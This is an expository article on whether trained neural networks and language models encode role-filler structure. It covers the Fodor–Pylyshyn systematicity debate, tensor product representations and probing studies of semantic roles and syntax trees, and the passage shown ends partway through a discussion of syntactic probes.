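# Testing trained neural networks for implicit role-filler structure

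## Symbolic constituents and the role-filler idea

A neural network is a computer program that multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, called vectors, using settings that come from training examples instead of a programmer's rules. The large language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, and they encode all their information about a sentence in vectors. Linguists instead describe a sentence as a structure with parts, such as a subject, a verb and an object, each in its own place. Logicians describe formulas in the same way, and programmers do the same with code. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have devised tests of whether the vectors inside trained networks, which look nothing like these structures, can still be broken down into elements paired with positions. The results bear on an older argument in the philosophy of mind about whether structured thought requires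 representations with parts.

The sentences "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" share all their words but differ in who chases whom. If a network had one vector for each word and represented a sentence by adding them up, both sentences would get the same vector, because addition ignores order. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) use this pair in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* and note that the same problem arises outside language, since 4 − 7 is not 7 − 4, and "if P, then Q" is not "if Q, then P". Language models can handle all of these cases, so their vectors must somehow record which element goes where. Cognitive scientists call the question of how a network could do this the binding problem, though they usually ask it about the brain. In what follows, a binding is whatever in a network records that a given element has a given position.

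### Why systematic thought seemed to need constituents

In the 1980s a growing group of psychologists, the connectionists, proposed neural networks as models of the mind. The best-known reply was Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which defended what they called the Classical view. On this view, complex mental representations have parts, and their meaning depends on what the parts mean and how they fit together. Mental processes also respond to that structure. For example, a rule that takes "P and Q" to "P" applies to anything of that form, however complicated P and Q are.

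To illustrate the contrast, they imagined two machines that infer A from A&B. One writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears there, it writes P. The other is a small network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The inscription "A&B" on the tape contains an inscription of "A", whereas the node labelled "A&B" has no part that stands for A. The node's label contains "A", but the label has no effect on how the network runs. Philosophers call a particular physical occurrence of a symbol a token, so the tape machine, which is the Classical one, has tokened constituents, meaning parts that are physically present whenever the whole is.

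Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument that mental representations have constituents starts from the observation that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English by memorising a phrase book might understand only one of them, since one can learn each entry separately, but real speakers never do. Constituents make this easy to explain. A speaker who knows the words and has mastered the pattern of noun phrase, transitive verb, noun phrase can understand both sentences. If sentences were unstructured wholes, we would have no more reason to expect someone who understands one to understand the other than to expect someone who knows the word "rabbit" to know "tree". Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same argument about thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John, and the obvious explanation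 is that the two thoughts have the same parts, arranged differently. They called this property systematicity and were willing to bet that animals have it too. It would be strange if an animal could learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger.

This is an argument to the best explanation, so its strength depends on the lack of rival explanations. Fodor and Pylyshyn had two main objections to one rival, in which a network has a separate feature for each word in each position. Such a network represents "John loves Mary" as the set John-subject, loves, Mary-object, which distinguishes it from "Mary loves John". The first objection is that "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" has exactly the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". The natural repair is to add ever more specific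 features, such as being the agent of a loving of Mary, but this pushes the number of features towards the number of sentences in the language. The second objection matters more for the tests. If Mary-object and Mary-subject are both primitive, they have nothing in common but the spelling of their labels, so there is no reason why a system that has one should also have the other, and systematicity is again unexplained. McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models work this way for a related reason, which is that a model would have to learn an independent vector for every combination of word and position.

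Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks can have structure, since a network can always be used to implement a Classical machine, much as a computer can be built out of any suitable switches. They argued that the psychology would then be Classical and the network would be a detail of its construction. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) states the challenge this left for connectionists, which is to explain systematicity without merely implementing a classical architecture.

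### Wholes that contain their parts and wholes that yield them

A year after the critique appeared, the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that it had left out a whole class of representations. In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, van Gelder (1989) calls a scheme compositional in the general sense if its expressions have constituents according to some grammar. This definition doesn't specify how physical tokens of expressions are made. One way is to keep tokens of the parts inside the token of the whole, as the formula (P&Q) contains an inscription of P. Van Gelder called this concatenative compositionality. A scheme without it can still be functionally compositional if there are general, effective and reliable processes for producing wholes from their constituents and for recovering those constituents.

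Van Gelder's example comes from logic. In a Gödel numbering, each symbol has a number, and a formula's number is computed from those of its symbols. If "not" is 3 and P is 5, the formula "not P" is 2³ × 3⁵, or 1944. Factorising 1944 recovers the exponents 3 and 5, but the numeral itself contains neither digit. He points out that no part of it has the flat top found in every written 5.

He placed several connectionist techniques in this category, including the tensor products described below, and summed up the idea as "representations of structure need not be structured representations". This slogan overstates his view a little, because he also insists that such representations have internal structure, though not one made of symbols inside symbols. Vectors that a network constructs in similar ways end up near one another, and a process could in principle respond to those similarities. If so,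 a network could be systematic without its representations containing tokens of their constituents.

This answered Fodor and Pylyshyn only in part. They took the Classical commitment literally, holding that symbol structures correspond to physical structures in the brain and that those physical structures cause behaviour. Van Gelder acknowledged that anyone who gives up concatenation also gives up this explanation and needs another account of how the processes work. He wrote that connectionists had scarcely begun to supply one, but claimed that nothing in principle prevented them from doing so. This fairly modest claim turned an argument about what networks could never do into a question about what particular networks do. It is still disputed whether a part that can be recovered from a vector also counts as tokened in it.

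### Fillers, roles and the tensor product

Testing this in an actual network requires a specific proposal about how a vector might represent a structure. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky offered one in a conference paper, *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, and developed it at length in 1990 in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*.

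The role-filler idea first describes a structure without vectors, as a set of elements, called fillers, each paired with the position it occupies, called its role. In "cats chase dogs", the fillers are the three words and the roles are subject, verb and object. *Symbolic functions from neural computation* (Smolensky, 2012) gives a formal version in which each filler-role pair is a constituent of the structure, and different structures must have different sets of pairs. A structure can have more than one possible set of roles. The talk slides *Bridging the Divide Between Linguistics and NLP* (McCoy, 2025) analyse the list 3, 6, 7 both with the roles first, second and third and with the roles third-to-last, second-to-last and last. A hypothesis about which roles a network assigns is called a role scheme, and much of the experimental work compares role schemes.

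Now give every filler a vector f and every role a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r is a grid of numbers, a matrix, in which the entry in row j and column k is the j-th number of f times the k-th number of r. The tensor product representation (TPR) of a structure is the sum of these matrices over all its constituents:

s = Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

A small case shows how this works. Let the fillers be cat = (1, 0) and dog = (0, 1), and let the roles be subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1). The verb stays the same throughout, so it can be left out. Writing each matrix as its top row followed by its bottom row, "cat chases dog" comes out as follows:

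- cat ⊗ subject = [[1, 1], [0, 0]]
- dog ⊗ object = [[0, 0], [1, −1]]
- their sum = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

For "dog chases cat" the constituents are dog ⊗ subject = [[0, 0], [1, 1]] and cat ⊗ object = [[1, −1], [0, 0]], which add up to [[1, −1], [1, 1]]. The two sentences have different representations, whereas adding the noun vectors alone would have given (1, 1) for both.

Recovering a filler from the matrix is called unbinding. Multiplying the matrix for "cat chases dog" by the vector (1/2, 1/2) recovers its subject. To do this, we multiply each row by the vector, entry by entry, and add up the products. The top row gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and the bottom row gives 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, so the result is (1, 0), the vector for cat. This works because the product of (1/2, 1/2) with the subject vector is 1 and its product with the object vector is 0, which keeps the subject's filler unchanged and cancels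 the object's. The same vector applied to the other sentence gives (0, 1), which is dog. The vector (1/2, −1/2) recovers objects in the same way.

Such unbinding vectors exist for every role only if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them can be obtained by scaling and adding the others. If the verb is added back with the role vector (1, 0), this condition fails, because that vector is half the sum of the subject and object vectors. Any unbinding vector that yields 1 with subject and 0 with object must then yield 1/2 with verb, so unbinding the subject returns the vector for "cat" plus half the vector for "chase". If all roles have the same vector, word order is lost altogether and the TPR does no better than plain addition. Smolensky also asks for the filler vectors to be linearly independent, which guarantees that one can get from vectors back to symbols. McCoy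 and colleagues note that, in practice, unbinding can still be highly accurate when the role vectors are not linearly independent.

A TPR escapes the objection to primitive features like Mary-subject, because cat ⊗ subject and cat ⊗ object share a factor, the vector for cat, and the same recipe makes both. It also fits van Gelder's definition of functional compositionality rather well, since the tensor product and sum build the structure and unbinding takes it apart. Whether it is concatenative depends on the role vectors. The columns of the matrix for "cat chases dog" are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and neither is the vector for cat or for dog. With the simpler roles subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), the columns would have been the two noun vectors side by side. Writing fillers into separate slots is thus a special case of the TPR, and in the general case every number in the matrix may contribute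 to several constituents at once.

For trained networks there is a further complication. A network has no reason to lay out its numbers as a tidy matrix, so McCoy and colleagues work with a slightly looser form, W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b. Here W is a matrix that stretches, rotates and resizes the sum, and b is a fixed vector that shifts it. Networks can easily undo such changes, while a person looking at the resulting list of numbers would see no structure in it. One has to go looking for the structure with a test. (Some researchers have built networks around TPRs by design, but the tests concern networks that nobody designed that way.)

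### Where the vectors are and how to get at them

A network computes intermediate vectors, called hidden vectors, between its input and its output, usually in a series of steps called layers. Training produces whatever numbers are useful in these vectors, without anyone deciding what the numbers stand for.

The simplest networks to test have an encoder, which turns the input into a vector, and a decoder, which produces the output from that vector. McCoy describes a network that takes in "16 5 40" and produces "forty five sixteen". If the decoder receives only one vector, a network that does this reliably must encode both the numbers and their order in that vector. This is convenient for the experimenter, who can look for the whole structure in one place.

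Modern language models are harder to test because they produce many vectors for a single sentence. Most of them are transformers, a type of network that first splits its text into tokens. Here a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, not a token in the philosophers' sense. Each layer then produces one vector for each token. "Dogs jump." would typically be three tokens, counting the full stop, which makes 75 vectors across the 25 layers that McCoy and colleagues analyse in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. In most language models, a token's vector can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it. The vector for "Dogs" therefore cannot reflect the verb, while the vector for the full stop can reflect the whole sentence. Anyone testing such a model must first guess which vector holds which part of the structure.

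Researchers have two basic tools for studying these vectors. A probe is a small model trained to read some property from a hidden vector, such as whether the subject of the sentence is plural, without changing the network. In a causal intervention, researchers change a hidden vector and see whether the network's behaviour changes as their hypothesis predicts. For example, if a network stored "cat chases dog" as the matrix [[1, 1], [1, −1]], an experimenter could subtract cat ⊗ subject and add dog ⊗ subject, which gives [[0, 0], [2, 0]]. If the network then behaved as though its input had been "dog chases dog", that would be good evidence that the matrix works as the TPR describes. McCoy and colleagues report such edits on real models. After one edit, a network whose input was about a clever doctor helping a lawyer behaved as if the lawyer had been the clever one.

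### Four questions a test can ask

It is easy to say that a network "has" role-filler structure and to mean quite different things by it. The tests differ in which of these questions they can answer:

1. Is the information about fillers and roles present in the vector?
2. Is the vector built in the way the hypothesis describes?
3. Does the network use that structure?
4. Does the scheme extend to pairings of filler and role that it has not met?

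Presence is the weakest of these. A decoder that reverses lists without error shows that the information is present in its encoder's vector, and a successful probe can show the same for other representations. But information can be present in almost any form. A formula's Gödel number contains all the information about the formula, and an arbitrary serial number would do the same for a sentence if the probe could look it up.

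To find out how a vector is structured, a researcher has to choose a specific form, such as a TPR with a particular role scheme, and test whether vectors of that form can replace the network's own. This test concerns only the finished vector. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that networks actually compute tensor products, and they compare themselves to a biologist who describes a complete feather without explaining how feathers grow.

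A vector may have exactly the predicted form even if the network makes no use of that structure. McCoy and colleagues closely imitated the vectors that language models assign to full stops, but they checked the imitations with a separate decoder trained for the purpose, so the result did not show what the language models themselves did with the structure. They then substituted imitations directly into a language model. By Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition, a system is a Classical machine only if its operation depends on the structure of its symbols.

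Generalization to new pairings distinguishes a TPR from a stock of primitive features. If "scientist as subject" were an unanalysable unit, a model fitted to sentences in which "scientist" is never the subject would have no basis for handling sentences in which it is. McCoy and colleagues withheld the word from that role, and their fitted model still handled it there. This test comes closest to the old argument from systematicity, but it differs because the pairing was new only to the fitted model. The language model under study had almost certainly seen scientists as the subjects of sentences many times in training. The experiment therefore bears on how the network's vectors are put together, but leaves open whether the network could have understood such a sentence without having seen one.

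## Classifiers that read semantic roles from word vectors

The simplest way to look for roles in a trained network is to test whether a probe can predict them from its vectors. These are usually semantic roles, which record who did what to whom. In "the dog chased the cat", the dog is the agent, the participant that acts, and the cat is the patient, the participant acted on. "The cat was chased by the dog" has the same agent and patient, although its grammatical subject is now the cat. "The cat chased the dog" keeps the words and grammar of the first sentence but reverses the roles. To identify the roles correctly in all three sentences, a network has to combine word order with grammatical construction.

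To build such a probe, researchers run sentences through a trained network without changing its weights. From each sentence they take the vectors of the predicate, usually the verb, and of one phrase that goes with it. They train a small classifier to identify the phrase's role from those vectors, using sentences that linguists have labelled, and test it on other sentences. The classifier never receives the rest of the sentence. If it succeeds, either the network has encoded information about the surrounding words in the vectors, or the predicate and phrase alone are enough to identify the role. Researchers therefore train a second classifier on context-free vectors, in which "dog" has the same vector in every sentence. The difference between the two scores measures how much the context contributed.

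### Edge probing

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, turned this into a general procedure called edge probing. It treats a linguist's analysis of a sentence as a set of labelled links, or edges, between stretches of text, and the probe predicts one label at a time. Given "pushed" and "Mary" from "Mary pushed John", for example, it should answer that Mary is the agent. Semantic roles were one of eight tasks. The others included parts of speech, grammatical dependencies and coreference, which is the question of whether two expressions refer to the same thing. (Other probes try to recover a sentence's whole syntax tree.)

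Tenney and colleagues probed the leading networks of the time, including ELMo, which processes text word by word, and BERT, an early transformer from Google. They scored the probes by F1, which penalises both wrong and missed labels and has a maximum of 100. On core roles such as agent and patient, ELMo's context-free vectors gave 73.6 and its full vectors 92.6. For the larger version of BERT, the scores were 76.3 and 94.6. The gain from context was smaller for roles such as purpose and cause, where ELMo went from 75.4 to 84.1.

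The context-free scores are surprisingly high, but someone who knows only that the predicate is "eat" and the phrase is "strawberry ice cream" can also guess that the phrase is the patient. The further gain from contextual vectors does not require a network to represent the structure of the whole sentence either, because a nearby "was" or "by" is often enough to identify the role. When Tenney and colleagues let the context-free probe also use the two words on either side of each word, it captured 80 to 90 per cent of ELMo's performance on core roles.

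### What a probe can learn by itself

A powerful enough classifier, or probe, with enough training data can learn almost any task from vectors that only identify the words. Its accuracy may then reflect its own training more than anything the network has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. If the real task is to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, the matching control task assigns every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it keeps in all sentences. Because these tags follow no linguistic pattern, a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

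They compared linear probes, which only multiply the numbers in a vector by fixed weights and add them up, with probes that have a hidden layer of their own. All of them read ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

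The three are almost tied on the real task, but the probe with the large hidden layer can memorise random tags almost as well as real ones. On another task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, that probe scored 92.3 per cent on the real version and 93.0 per cent on the random one, so the first score alone is very little evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which part of a network looks best. Part-of-speech accuracy was higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but the linear probe was more selective on the second layer, at 31.4.

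Edge probing also used a classifier with a hidden layer, but its context-free baseline partly controls for memorisation because the baseline's classifier could memorise just as well. Another safeguard is to train the same probe on an untrained network. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) did this in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, using small transformers trained on Wikipedia articles. The probe had to find the answer to questions such as "Who took a walk?" in a sentence. With their largest model frozen, it reached an F1 of 44.7, compared with 26.1 for a network of the same design with random weights. Training the whole model on the task raised the score to 65.8. Learning to predict text therefore added some information about roles to the vectors, but much less than the model could acquire from direct training.

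Control tasks are still a standard check, and the 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents them as one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind them, that success on random labels must be due to the probe alone. Its probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite. The objection seems right to me as far as it goes, because a probe can memorise a word's tag only if the vector makes the word easy to identify.

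Control labels leave a bigger problem unsolved for semantic roles. The labels are random, so a probe has to memorise them word by word, but a noun's meaning helps predict its role, since a chef is more likely than an onion to do the chopping. A probe can learn from a few examples that people tend to be agents and apply this to nouns outside its training data. It could therefore be highly selective without detecting who did what in a particular sentence.

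### Sentences in which word meanings mislead

One remedy is to test probes on cases where words' typical meanings suggest the wrong answer. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) trained a separate probe on each layer of BERT and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to distinguish subjects from objects. They then split the test nouns into prototypical ones, which had the role their context-free vectors suggested (such as "chef" as a subject), and non-prototypical ones, which had the other role (such as "onion" as a subject).

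For prototypical nouns, the probes were accurate from the first layer to the last. For other nouns, the early layers mostly reflected the word's typical role, and the probes became accurate only after the middle layers. This difference is hard to see in an average over all nouns, because prototypical nouns are much more common in ordinary text.

Papadimitriou and colleagues also swapped the subjects and objects of real sentences, producing sentences like "The onion chopped the chef". The two versions contain the same words, yet probes on the higher layers classified the nouns in both with high accuracy. When the researchers scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, accuracy on non-prototypical nouns fell close to chance, so knowing roughly which noun came first would not have been enough.

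So these vectors reflect word order, at least for subjects and objects. Semantic roles are harder, because the subject of a passive sentence is the patient.

### Reversed roles in hidden vectors and attention heads

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, used passives to separate semantic roles from syntax. They started with 94 sentences in which the two people could plausibly swap roles, such as "the lawyer saved the author". They compared each with a passive paraphrase, "the author was saved by the lawyer", and with a reversal, "the author saved the lawyer". They tested BERT, GPT-2 and two larger models, Llama 2 (seven billion parameters) and Persimmon (eight billion). None had been fine-tuned after pretraining on text.

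In all four models, the original sentence's vector was closer to the reversal's than to the paraphrase's. By contrast, 117 people who rated the similarity of such pairs gave shared roles more weight than shared syntax. But overall similarity depends on whatever takes up most of a vector, so a small part of it could still encode roles.

The second experiment looked for such a part. Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, in 12 constructions, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They trained a linear classifier to judge, from the difference between two sentences' vectors, whether the sentences had the same roles or reversed ones. They trained it on ten constructions and tested it on the other two, repeating this for every possible choice of two. Accuracy was mostly below 0.6, with chance at 0.5. In the best layer,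 in GPT-2, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which constructions were left out, so the classifier had hardly found a general code for roles.

The results were better for attention heads, the components of a transformer that set how much each word's vector draws on those of other words. The researchers examined these only in BERT, where each word's vector can draw on both earlier and later words. The classifier reached 0.79 using the attention weights of the best head. In that head, the verb's weight on the agent was higher than its weight on the patient in most of the constructions. BERT therefore extracts roles, even if they have little influence on its vector for the whole sentence.

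For comparison, 70.3 per cent of the human participants rated pairs with the same roles as more similar than pairs with reversed roles, which Denning and colleagues treat as an implicit accuracy of 0.703. This is a loose standard, since nobody asked the participants to identify the agent, and they would presumably have done better if asked.

The low scores for hidden vectors may also be partly due to the question the classifier had to answer. Suppose each sentence's vector contained a number that was +1 when the man was the giver and −1 when the woman was. Subtracting one sentence's number from the other's would give 0 if the roles were the same, and +2 or −2 if they were reversed, depending on which sentence came first. A linear classifier can apply only one cut-off to this difference, and no single cut-off separates 0 from both +2 and −2. If the pairs came in both orders, the classifier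 could have missed even this very simple code.

### Role decoding in newer models

In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a probe could identify a noun as the agent or the patient, using newer and larger models. Their sentences used three pairs of nouns, such as doctor and nurse, in four types of construction. Each noun appeared in both roles and in both positions, so a probe could not infer role from position. A linear probe reading the vector at the end of the sentence was correct 98.9 per cent of the time for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, and about as often for two of Google's Gemma 3 models.

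These probes were trained and tested on the same pair of nouns. When Dawlah and colleagues trained a probe on two pairs and tested it on the third, accuracy fell to 28.3 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They attribute the drop below chance to the probing set-up. At the noun's own position, accuracy on a new pair was slightly above chance, at 59 to 64 per cent, but a random 16-dimensional slice of the same vectors did about as well.

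A TPR shows how decoding can be nearly perfect within a pair and still fail to transfer. In the small example used earlier, "cat chases dog" had the matrix [[1, 1], [1, −1]] and "dog chases cat" had [[1, −1], [1, 1]]. Subtracting the second from the first gives:

[[0, 2], [0, −2]] = (cat − dog) ⊗ (subject − object)

The direction that separates the two sentences depends on the nouns as well as the roles, so a probe that finds it for doctor and nurse may not work for driver and passenger. The same would be true if "doctor as agent" and "nurse as agent" were unrelated primitive features, as in the scheme that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. High accuracy within a pair therefore cannot distinguish role-filler structure from unrelated features. Zhang and McCoy (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that the reverse question, which filler has a given role,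 suits a linear probe better because answering it amounts to unbinding.

Accurate decoding also doesn't guarantee that a model will handle harder sentences correctly. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found that open models performed near chance on sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which attach two people to the same object, although recent frontier models could handle them.

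### Removing what a probe finds

A successful probe does not show whether the network itself uses the property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by removing properties from BERT's vectors and measuring how well it could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for the property and deleted the directions in the vector that the probe relied on. They repeated this with a new probe on what was left until no probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Because deleting any directions might hurt performance, they also deleted an equal number of random directions for comparison.

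Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly. The results for its final layer were as follows:

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word prediction after deletion (%) | After random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
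| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could identify phrase boundaries quite well, but removing that information did not harm BERT's predictions. Across the six properties they tested, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much BERT's predictions depended on it.

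The dependency result is weak evidence that BERT uses grammatical dependencies in particular, because deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors leaves only 30, and random deletion was nearly as destructive. BERT could also see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was about 58 per cent before any deletion, and deleting phrase boundaries lowered it by 0.8 to 1.5 points, somewhat more than random deletion did. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little. It may also use them in earlier layers, which a deletion at the final layer cannot reveal.

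None of these six properties is a semantic role. Griffiths and Musolesi came closer by disabling individual units that responded selectively to agents, then training each model on the role questions. The F1 for agents fell by 2.9 and 1.9 points in their two smallest models but rose by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two larger ones, so the units that looked like agent detectors in the larger models were, if anything, hurting performance. Each figure comes from a single run, and training after the deletion could have let the models compensate. Still, the same shift with size appeared in repeated runs on other models.

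A linear probe's failure also does not prove that a network does without the information. Dawlah and colleagues examined a small part of each model's vectors, made up of directions that push the model towards particular output words. At the noun's position, probes that read only this part did no better than chance on new noun pairs. Yet when the researchers deleted its ten most active directions at that position in the larger Gemma model, accuracy on questions about roles fell from 99 to 74 per cent. Accuracy fell much less on questions that required only recalling a participant, and deleting random directions did almost no damage. The other two models showed no clear damage specific to roles.

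Researchers can also replace vectors instead of deleting parts of them. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) describes experiments on questions about the relative positions of objects. Swapping the object a question asks about with the reference object changes the right answer. When the experimenters replaced the vectors for both object names in the reversed question with those from the original, the model largely returned to its original answer. Those vectors evidently affect how the model assigns the two roles, but replacing them whole doesn't show which part of each vector is responsible.

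## Probes that recover syntax trees from distances between word vectors

Edge probing tests one pair of phrases at a time. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) asked whether the vectors of all the words in a sentence, taken together, have the shape of its syntax tree. They used dependency trees, in which every word except the root is linked to the word it grammatically depends on. The number of links between two words is their tree distance. In a 2019 blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The word "store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four links away in the tree, while "chef" is only one link away from "was", because it is the chef who has no food. The distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, since the linked words are the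 ones at distance 1.

### From vectors to a tree

The probe is a single matrix, B. A network's vectors hold a good deal besides syntax, so the raw distances between them need not follow the tree, and B is meant to keep only the part that does. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a sentence through the network and take each word's vector, h, from one layer.
2. For each pair of words i and j, compute the predicted distance ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖². To do this, subtract one vector from the other, multiply the result by B, square each of the numbers that come out and add up the squares.
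3. Adjust B to shrink the average gap between predicted distances and tree distances, using thousands of sentences that linguists have parsed.
4. For a new sentence, compute all the predicted distances and draw the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance.

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than ordinary ones but left open why. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, offered a mathematical reason, which a four-word sentence is enough to illustrate. The tree of "Dogs chase small cats" links "dogs" to "chase", "cats" to "chase" and "small" to "cats". Let each link be a step of length 1 in a direction perpendicular to all the others:

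- chase = (0, 0, 0)
- dogs = (1, 0, 0), one step from "chase"
- cats = (0, 1, 0), one step from "chase" in a new direction
- small = (0, 1, 1), one step from "cats" in another new direction

Going from "dogs" to "small" changes the three numbers by −1, 1 and 1. The squares of these changes add up to 3, which is the tree distance. The squared distances from "dogs" to "cats" and from "chase" to "small" are both 2, which also match the tree distances. The same construction works for any tree if the space has one dimension for each link, because each perpendicular step adds 1 to the squared distance by Pythagoras' theorem.

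Ordinary straight-line distances between word vectors cannot always equal the number of edges between words in a syntax tree. In "She gave him flowers", the other three words attach directly to "gave", so each should be 1 away from "gave" and 2 away from the other two. This requires "gave" to be exactly halfway between "she" and "him" on a straight line, and also halfway between "she" and "flowers". "Him" and "flowers" would then be at the same point, although they should be 2 apart.

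The steps can even be in random directions, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to one another. Coenen and colleagues proved that a tree built from such steps has approximately the right squared distances.

Hewitt and Manning tested ELMo and BERT on newspaper sentences. They scored each probe by the share of links it recovered, ignoring the direction of the links, and by the correlation between predicted and true distances:

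| Source of the tree | Links recovered (%) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo's context-free vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| The same, averaged with nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| The same, passed through an untrained layer | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

Nearly half of all links in English join neighbouring words, so a score of 50 per cent is weak evidence that a model encodes syntax. The untrained layer is a better baseline because it has the same design as ELMo's first layer and lacks only the training, which evidently added 17 points. The trees also took up few dimensions. Restricting B's output to 64 or 128 dimensions, compared with 1,024 in ELMo and BERT-large, barely reduced accuracy.

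A second matrix was fitted so that the squared length of a word's vector matched the word's depth in the tree. It identified the root word about 90 per cent of the time in BERT-large. Depth also gives each link a direction, since the deeper of two linked words depends on the other.

### Adding the type of each link

In the space that the structural probe finds, "the cat chases the mouse" and "the mouse chases the cat" have the same tree distances. Both nouns are one link from the verb, and the distances don't show which is the subject. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) added this information with a "polar probe" in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*.

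They use the direction of the difference between two word vectors as well as its length. They trained B to match tree distances, as before, and also to make links of the same type point the same way and links of different types perpendicular. In the four-word example, the step from "chase" to "dogs" is (1, 0, 0), and the step from "chase" to any other subject should now be (1, 0, 0) too. Averaging the steps for each type gives a prototype vector for subjects, one for objects, and so on. To classify a new link, the probe picks the prototype closest to lying on the same line as the step. If the step points the opposite way from the prototype, the head and dependent are reversed.

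Diego-Simón and colleagues applied the polar probe to BERT-large, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They measured how well the angle between two links predicts whether the links are of the same type, where guessing scores 50 per cent. The polar probe scored 95 per cent, the structural probe 74 per cent, and a polar probe on an untrained network 50 per cent. On a stricter measure, the share of links with the correct words, type and direction, the polar probe scored 70.2 per cent for BERT-large, 62.9 for Llama 2 and 60.6 for Mistral. Its Llama 2 score was roughly 90 per cent higher than the structural probe's.

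The raw vectors, without a probe, scored 80 per cent on the angle test. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that this is because words of the same part of speech cluster together. A link between "the" and a noun is almost certainly a determiner link, so a probe can identify many link types from parts of speech alone. Subject and object links are a fairer test because both typically join a noun to a verb, and the polar probe did give them different directions. Typical meanings could still help to tell subjects from objects, as they did with chefs and onions.

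The polar probe comes closer to role-filler structure because its prototypes are reusable. The same subject vector applies to every verb and every noun, much as a role vector in a TPR applies to every filler. But the probe is trained to match both link types and tree distances, and these goals conflict. In "small black cats", both adjectives attach to "cats" by the same type of link. If the same vector represented both links, "small" and "black" would have the same position, although they are two links apart in the tree. A prototype thus shows that a word is a modifier but not which one, so training has to trade one goal off against the other.

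### Nonsense words and distant subjects

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, suspected that syntax probes, like probes for roles, were recovering trees partly from what words mean. They trained probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on nonsense in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", made by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that had the right endings. The trees stayed the same, so a probe that responded only to syntax should have done just as well on the nonsense.

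It did not. A variant of the structural probe trained to predict the whole tree correctly recovered on average 15.4 percentage points fewer links across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. With BERT, it still beat the best comparable baseline by 20.4 points. The original structural probe did worse against a baseline that ignores the words and returns the most common tree for a sentence of that length. With BERT, its lead in correlation over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and with GPT-2 it did slightly worse than simply linking each word to the next.

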